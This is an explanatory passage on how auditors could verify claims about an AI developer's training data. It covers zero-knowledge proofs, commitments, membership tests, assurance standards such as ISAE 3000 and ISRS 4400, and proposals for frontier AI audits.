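A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation is correct without revealing the private inputs, and it doesn't require trust in a chip maker. Much of a language model's computation consists of very large sums, which the verifier can check without adding them up again. For a sum of 2³⁰ terms, about 30 rounds of random challenges are enough, and a developer that cheated would almost certainly fail one of them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is very slow. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a three-month training run would take the same hardware about 250 years.

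In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this work by proving a narrower claim. The developer first commits to the model's weights. The auditor then reveals some texts, and the developer returns the model's loss on them with a proof that the committed weights produced it. This removes doubts about whether a commercial interface rounded or filtered the results or used a different version of the model. But the membership test is no stronger, and the proof doesn't show which data the model was trained on.

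| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' checkpoint tests | 1 billion weights | About 1.3% of the training compute |
| Liu and Sharma's signed record | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues' secure hardware | 124 million (full training), 8 billion (fine-tuning) | 5.6% and at most 2.3% more time |
| Proofs of fine-tuning steps, in Xia and colleagues' review | 13 billion | Two to four minutes per step |
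| Liang and colleagues' proof of a loss | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens, main operations only |

With the last method, testing 5,990 emails on a model with 13 billion weights would take about nine days if each email needed its own proof, and far longer on a model many times larger.

Proofs could eventually make a lookup service trustworthy too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request any computation on the committed data, such as a search for Ana's email, and get a proof with the answer.

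### Which claims the evidence can support

The three sample claims need different amounts of access:

| Access | "We used this public dataset" | "We did not use private messages" | "We have listed every source" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup service | Some support | Little, because the index may omit them | None |
| Contracts, logs and tested controls | Good | Moderate | Moderate |
| Data, code and checkpoints | Good | Little for small additions | Little for small additions |
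| A proof of every training step | Very good | Good, if the auditor can recognize private messages | Good, if each text has a traceable origin |

Commitments have no row because they only preserve whatever the other records show.

A proof of every training step doesn't show where the texts came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) points out that verifying training means little without credible claims about the data. A developer could commit to a file called "licensed letters" that contains Ana's mailbox, and the proof would still be valid. It could also train an older model on private messages, have that model write a million artificial emails, and train the new model on those. The new model's records would then accurately list only synthetic data. An auditor would need the contracts to detect the mislabeled file and the older model's records to trace the artificial emails to the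 private messages.

### What the auditor's report could say

A training-data summary isn't a set of accounts, so an auditor would probably report on it under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for assurance on other subjects. The standard has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the level a financial audit requires, the auditor gives an opinion, for example that a developer's list of public datasets is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the list is materially wrong.

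ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria, so the parties would have to define "private message" before anyone searched for one. They would need to decide, for example, whether an email still counts after a hacker has posted it on a public forum. The standard also allows a report on part of a subject if this serves a rational purpose, so an auditor could report on the list of public datasets alone. The ban on piecemeal opinions that applies to audits of accounts would not apply here.

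Readers could easily put too much trust in limited assurance on the claim about private messages. An auditor's statement that "nothing came to our attention" means very little if the main procedure was a test that misses 95% of the messages the developer used.

An agreed-upon procedures report avoids this by giving no opinion. Under ISRS 4400, another IAASB standard, the client and the accountant agree on specific procedures, and the accountant reports the findings. The accountant might write, "We searched the committed dataset for 299 emails drawn at random from the provider's consenting users and found none." Readers must draw their own conclusions, which would be hard for most email users. But the format suits membership tests, because the accountant can state the texts tested, the threshold and the number of flags without claiming that they prove anything.

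Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex launched in January 2024, already certifies models whose developers have not used copyrighted work without a license. Developers must own the training data, license it from someone entitled to license it, or use data that is in the public domain or under a suitable open license. They must also check their suppliers' rights and keep records of the data used for each model. The assessment relies mainly on the developer's written submission, so it resembles a review of how controls are designed more than an auditor's test of whether they worked.

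In principle, the certification would protect Ana better than a tick box in her brother's mail settings. The writer of an email normally holds the copyright, so her brother's consent wouldn't license the use of her words.

Proposals for auditing the largest developers would give auditors more access but focus on other risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information, including training processes, governance records and staff. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction. The origin of training data isn't a separate category, but an auditor with that access could examine it in the same audit.

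Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for leading AI systems in general. They recommend the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Only the fourth would let an auditor rule out material deception by the company, so an auditor would need it to show that a developer isn't hiding a store of private messages. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels infeasible at present.

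They also call for a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, has founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to promote such audits. Developers also face some legal pressure to accept outside scrutiny. The EU's code of practice says that developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access to test them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026). But access to test a model doesn't include access to its training data.

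### Membership tests as a surprise check

An auditor with access to records would no longer depend on membership tests but could still use them to look for data that the records omit. The developer would commit to its data and weights before the auditor revealed which emails to test, so that it could not tailor either to the test. Auditors sometimes count a shop's cash without warning for a similar reason.

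If the developer included private messages by accident and its records are complete, an auditor can look up every flagged email in the committed data and dismiss those that aren't there as false alarms. If the developer hid the messages, they will be missing from the records too. Among 5,990 emails, the weak test from the sampling calculations would flag about 60 if the developer had used none of them, and about 62 if it had secretly used 1%. In both cases the search would find none of the flagged emails, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the developer had used any.

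The saved checkpoints would help more. An auditor could score each suspect email at every checkpoint and look for a sudden jump in its score between two checkpoints, as Choi and colleagues do for declared texts. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works for single emails on a large model. It should work better for whole collections, such as mailboxes that appear in the developer's purchase records but not in its training log.
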